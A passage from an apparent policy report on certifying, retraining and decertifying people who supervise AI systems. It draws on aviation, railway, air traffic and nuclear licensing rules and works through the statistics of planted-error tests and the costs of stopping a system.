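van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, recommend auditing doctors' performance with and without AI separately. They also recommend regular practice with the AI switched off. An opinion piece, World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, goes further and asks whether every overseer could still do the job without the AI.

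That test is too strict for some work. Someone who checks an AI system's credit decisions needs to recognise a misread income, but not to calculate a credit score by hand. The test makes more sense where the worst errors are omissions, as in colonoscopy, because the supervisor has to find what the system missed.

Practice without AI may also harm patients. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by 8.1 percentage points. If that figure holds in routine care, though some observational studies suggest it does not, doctors would miss adenomas in about eight more of every 100 patients they examined without AI. A hospital could avoid this by having doctors practise on recorded examinations. Before requiring any practice, it could check whether its own doctors' unaided detection rate has fallen, since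 many hospitals already record these rates. It should not wait for an annual renewal to check, because the Polish decline appeared within about three months.

### What an update does to a certificate

An update can leave a supervisor with a valid certificate and outdated knowledge. Suppose a hospital runs the old and new versions of a scan-reading tool on the same 2,000 scans. The old version makes 40 errors and the new one makes 30, but only ten of the errors are the same. The tool has improved, but 20 of its errors are new, and a radiologist who had learned where the old version went wrong would look for them in the wrong places.

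Airlines have a similar problem when a manufacturer changes an aircraft. In the United States, the FAA compares the new variant with the one pilots already fly and sets one of five levels of "differences training". At level A, pilots can read a bulletin. Level B adds instruction such as a computer course, and levels C and D require increasingly realistic training devices. Level E requires a full flight simulator or the aircraft itself, and pilots usually need a new type rating.

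A similar scale for AI supervisors could have four levels, based on how much the system's failures have changed.

| Level | Example of a change | What the supervisor needs |
|---|---|---|
| No action | A security patch that leaves the outputs unchanged on a fixed set of test cases | Nothing; the deployer records the update |
| Notice | A warning moves to another part of the screen | A short written notice, read before the next shift |
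| Retraining | The tool misses fewer small bleeds but more of those on blurred scans | Practice with the new errors, with feedback |
| Retesting | A new model replaces the old one, or the tool starts to clear scans that a radiologist used to read | A new test with planted errors before supervising alone |

The last example in the table would require a new test even if the software had not changed, because the supervisor's job changes when a tool that once advised a radiologist starts deciding alone.

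Small updates can add up to a large change. If each update replaces a tenth of a system's characteristic errors, more than half of them will be new after seven updates (1 − 0.9⁷ = 52 per cent). The deployer should therefore compare each new version with the one on which the supervisor was last trained or tested. If it compared each version only with the previous one, every update might seem too small to justify retraining.

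Someone also has to choose the level, and the vendor has an interest in choosing a low one. The Boeing 737 Max shows the danger. The FAA allowed pilots of the previous 737 to switch to the Max after a computer course, without simulator training. The course did not cover MCAS, new software that could push the aircraft's nose down. After MCAS contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people, the FAA required simulator training before pilots could fly the Max again. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

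A regulator that relies on the vendor's description of an update could make the same mistake. A deployer can protect itself by running its own fixed set of cases on every new version. If the model runs on the vendor's computers, the deployer should also run them regularly between versions, because the vendor might change the model without announcing it. This only works if the cases cover the situations where the system is likely to have changed, so the deployer would need to add cases from time to time.

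Unlike many deployers of AI, nuclear plants control when their own equipment changes. Part 55's standard requalification programme must make operators aware of changes to the plant's design and procedures, and Part 53 requires the plant to revise its training when such changes are relevant. A deployer could get some of this control by contract, for example with a right to keep the old version for 30 days while its supervisors retrain. If the update fixes a dangerous fault, waiting could be worse than installing it immediately, so the deployer could install it and have two people check every output until they have completed their training.

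### How three industries withdraw certificates

American railways certify their own locomotive engineers (train drivers) under programmes that the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) approves. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Revocation of certification* requires a railway to revoke an engineer's certificate once it becomes convinced that the engineer no longer meets the requirements, so it can't overlook a serious violation even when it is short of drivers.

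The Code of Federal Regulations' *Qualification and Certification of Locomotive Engineers* (1991) lists only a few operating violations for which an engineer loses certification. These are, broadly, passing a stop signal, exceeding the speed limit by at least 10 mph, skipping required brake tests, entering a main line without permission, and disabling a safety device. Separate provisions cover alcohol and drugs. An engineer loses the certificate for 30 days after one operating violation, 180 days after a second within two years, a year after a third within three years, and three years after a fourth. If the period is a year or less, the engineer can return halfway through it after retraining and an evaluation.

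An instructor or supervisor who is monitoring an engineer also loses their own certificate if they fail to take appropriate action to prevent a violation. They do not have to prevent it "at all costs", and warning the engineer may be enough. Under a similar standard, a person supervising an AI system could keep their certificate if they responded sensibly to what they could see, even if the harm happened anyway.

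While a case is pending, the railway suspends the engineer's certificate and offers a hearing before someone who did not investigate the case. An engineer who loses there can go to a review board at the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) and then to an administrative hearing. The FRA's *Qualification and Certification of Locomotive Engineers* (2026) strengthened the engineer's position. A railway's decision must now state the facts it found and the basis for them. At the administrative hearing, the railway always carries the burden of proof, even if the board has already ruled in its favour.

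European air traffic control has a quicker and milder procedure for doubts about a person's fitness. Under EASA's *Regulation (EU) 2015/340* (2015), a controller who doubts that they can work safely must stop working and declare "provisional inability" to their employer. The employer can also declare it. Possible grounds include fatigue, illness, stress after a serious incident, and failure to meet a competence requirement. If the problem is medical or involves intoxication, provisional inability should last no more than seven days, during which the controller can consult a specialist doctor. Only the national authority can suspend or revoke the licence itself.

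This procedure separates whether someone should work tonight from whether they should keep their licence. It would suit a remote assistant who had just watched a robotaxi hit someone, or a reviewer who had slept for only three hours. But people are unlikely to declare themselves unfit if nobody can take over their shift, so a deployer that adopted the procedure would need spare staff.

At the new nuclear plants, the NRC can suspend an individual operator's licence for breaking its rules, for conduct that endangers the plant, or for alcohol or drug offences. The eCFR lets it do so whenever it considers a suspension "desirable".

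| | Locomotive engineers (US) | Air traffic controllers (EU) | Reactor operators under Part 53 (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds | Listed operating violations; alcohol and drugs | Doubt about safe work for provisional inability; breach of licensing requirements for withdrawal | Breach of the rules; hazardous conduct; alcohol and drugs |
| Who decides | The railway | Controller or employer for provisional inability; national authority for withdrawal | NRC |
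| Interim measure | Suspension until the railway decides | Immediate stop to the work | Plant removes anyone who fails requalification |
| Appeal | FRA review board, then administrative hearing | National authority's procedures | NRC's general hearing procedures |

A closed list of offences like the railways' would work for AI supervisors when the conduct is always plainly wrong. It might include approving outputs without opening them, working while drunk, or switching off an alert without permission. The list would protect supervisors because an employer could not invent a new offence after a supervisor made a costly decision to stop the system.

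Missing an error should not be grounds for withdrawal, because even good supervisors miss some. Counting misses would also penalise the busiest people. If two supervisors each miss one error in ten, but one sees 20 errors a year and the other sees 200, the first will miss about two and the second about 20. A rule that revoked certificates after four misses would penalise the second supervisor, even though both catch the same share of errors.

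It is unclear whether any issuer has publicly withdrawn a certificate to supervise an AI system. Employers issue most of these certificates and have little reason to announce a withdrawal. Tesla told Senator Markey that it temporarily removes operators who have a gap in their knowledge, but this is a policy rather than a specific case. Arizona did not require a licence to supervise, so there was none to withdraw after the Uber crash in Tempe. California has withdrawn Pony.ai's permission to test over violations involving its test drivers, but the company held that permission, not the drivers.

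### How often a test removes the wrong person

Suppose a deployer tests each supervisor with ten planted errors and revokes the certificate of anyone who misses three or more. A supervisor who catches 90 per cent of errors on average would miss none with probability 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349, exactly one with probability 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ = 0.387, and exactly two with probability 45 × 0.1² × 0.9⁸ = 0.194. These add up to 0.930, so the rule would revoke the certificates of about 7 per cent of supervisors this good.

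Frequent testing makes the problem worse. If the deployer repeated the test every quarter, about 25 per cent of these competent people would fail at least once in a year (1 − 0.93⁴).

A second test would prevent most of these mistakes. If the deployer revoked a certificate only after two failures in a row, a competent supervisor would lose it with probability 0.07², or about 0.5 per cent. But this would let more weak supervisors stay. A longer second test would reduce that problem. For example, it could contain 30 errors, with revocation for missing seven or more, which keeps the pass mark at 80 per cent.

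| Errors the supervisor truly catches | Fails one test of 10 | Fails two tests of 10 | Fails a test of 10, then a test of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 70% | 62% | 38% | 52% |
| 60% | 83% | 69% | 82% |

The longer second test identifies both competent and weak supervisors better than repeating the short one does. It almost never removes someone who catches 90 per cent of errors, and it removes nearly as many of the weakest supervisors as a single short test would.

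If 90 supervisors in a team of 100 catch 90 per cent of errors and the other ten catch 60 per cent, a single test of ten errors would fail about six of the good supervisors and eight of the weak ones. More than two-fifths of those who lost their certificates would therefore be competent. With the longer second test, the deployer would still remove about eight weak supervisors, but would wrongly remove a good one in only about one in six rounds of testing.

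The calculation assumes that the two results are independent. They would not be if the supervisor was ill for both tests or if both tests used the same confusing images. The second test should therefore take place on another day and use new errors. Until its result is known, the supervisor should not work alone on anything dangerous, since someone who has failed once is much more likely than their colleagues to be weak. A colleague could check their decisions during this time, and the deployer should keep paying the supervisor.

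### When stopping the system costs money

An employer that can withdraw certificates may be tempted to withdraw them from supervisors who interrupt profitable work, and to keep supervisors who never do. An individual decision to stop a system can look foolish afterwards even when it was right.

Suppose stopping a factory's AI system for an hour costs €10,000, and the accident the supervisor fears would cost €1 million. Stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of an accident is above 1 per cent. If supervisors stop the system each time the chance is 2 per cent, about 98 of every 100 stops will prove unnecessary. Those 100 stops cost €1 million and prevent accidents that would have cost €2 million on average. A manager who judged each stop only by whether it proved necessary would count about 98 of them as mistakes, even though the decisions were sound.

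A rule protecting good-faith intervention would therefore have to judge supervisors on what they knew at the time. It could protect anyone who can point to something in the output or on the screen that gave them reason to stop the system, but it need not cover someone who stops it several times a day for no reason. The false-alarm rate in a test is better evidence of needless stopping than the record of live stops, because the tester knows which outputs were correct.

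Existing law covers only part of this. American law protects railway workers from retaliation if they report a safety hazard. EU law protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, but an overseer who rejects a doubtful output may not be reporting any breach.

An employer that reviews only supervisors' interventions gives them a reason to let everything through, because a missed error may never be discovered. Reviewing a random sample of accepted outputs is fairer but expensive. If one output in 500 is wrong and a supervisor catches 90 per cent of the errors, only about one accepted output in 5,000 is a missed error. Planting errors would reveal the supervisor's misses at much lower cost, and the deployer could also count any errors that customers or patients report later.

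Supervisors know about some misses that nobody else has noticed. On American railways that join a voluntary scheme, an engineer can confidentially report a close call to an independent organisation. If that organisation and a joint review team of regulators, managers and unions accept the report, the railway cannot revoke the engineer's certificate for the reported violation. A similar scheme for AI supervisors would give up some punishments in return for information about how the system fails. This seems a good exchange, except when the supervisor acted recklessly.

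The right to appeal to an outside body matters most when the employer also issues the certificate, as it does for California's remote assistants. The railways' experience suggests that a formal right of appeal may not be enough. Two labour organisations told the Federal Railroad Administration that railways might use revocation to retaliate against engineers, and asked it to penalise those that did. The agency thought they might be overstating the risk, partly because engineers had asked for an administrative hearing in fewer than 1 per cent of revocations. It encouraged people to report any retaliation.

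The figure is weak reassurance. Engineers may rarely ask for a hearing because most revocations are justified, or because a 30-day revocation could be over before the hearing begins. An appeal for AI supervisors would have to be quick to be useful. A panel that included someone from outside the company could review the screen recording and the supervisor's reasons within a week or two, since reviewing a recording is easier than reconstructing what happened on a train.

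The same rule change ended the agency's obligation to take part in every hearing. The unions objected that its participation acts as a check on the railways. The agency replied that the presiding officer is responsible for fairness, and that it can still join when it has something to contribute. A regulator of AI supervisors would probably also have to choose which hearings to join, but it could always take part when a supervisor lost the certificate soon after stopping the system.

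Employers could also avoid these safeguards by letting a certificate lapse. A manager could leave a troublesome supervisor off the roster until they no longer met the recency requirement, or move them to a post that doesn't need the certificate. Under Part 55, a plant can end an operator's licence by deciding that the operator no longer needs it. American railways could once get round the revocation rules in a similar way, by replacing an engineer's certificate with a more restrictive one. In 2009 the Federal Railroad Administration prohibited railways from doing this while the original certificate was still valid. For AI supervisors, an issuer could allow an appeal whenever a certificate lapses within, say, six months of the supervisor stopping the system, and require the employer to show that it had another reason for taking them off the work.
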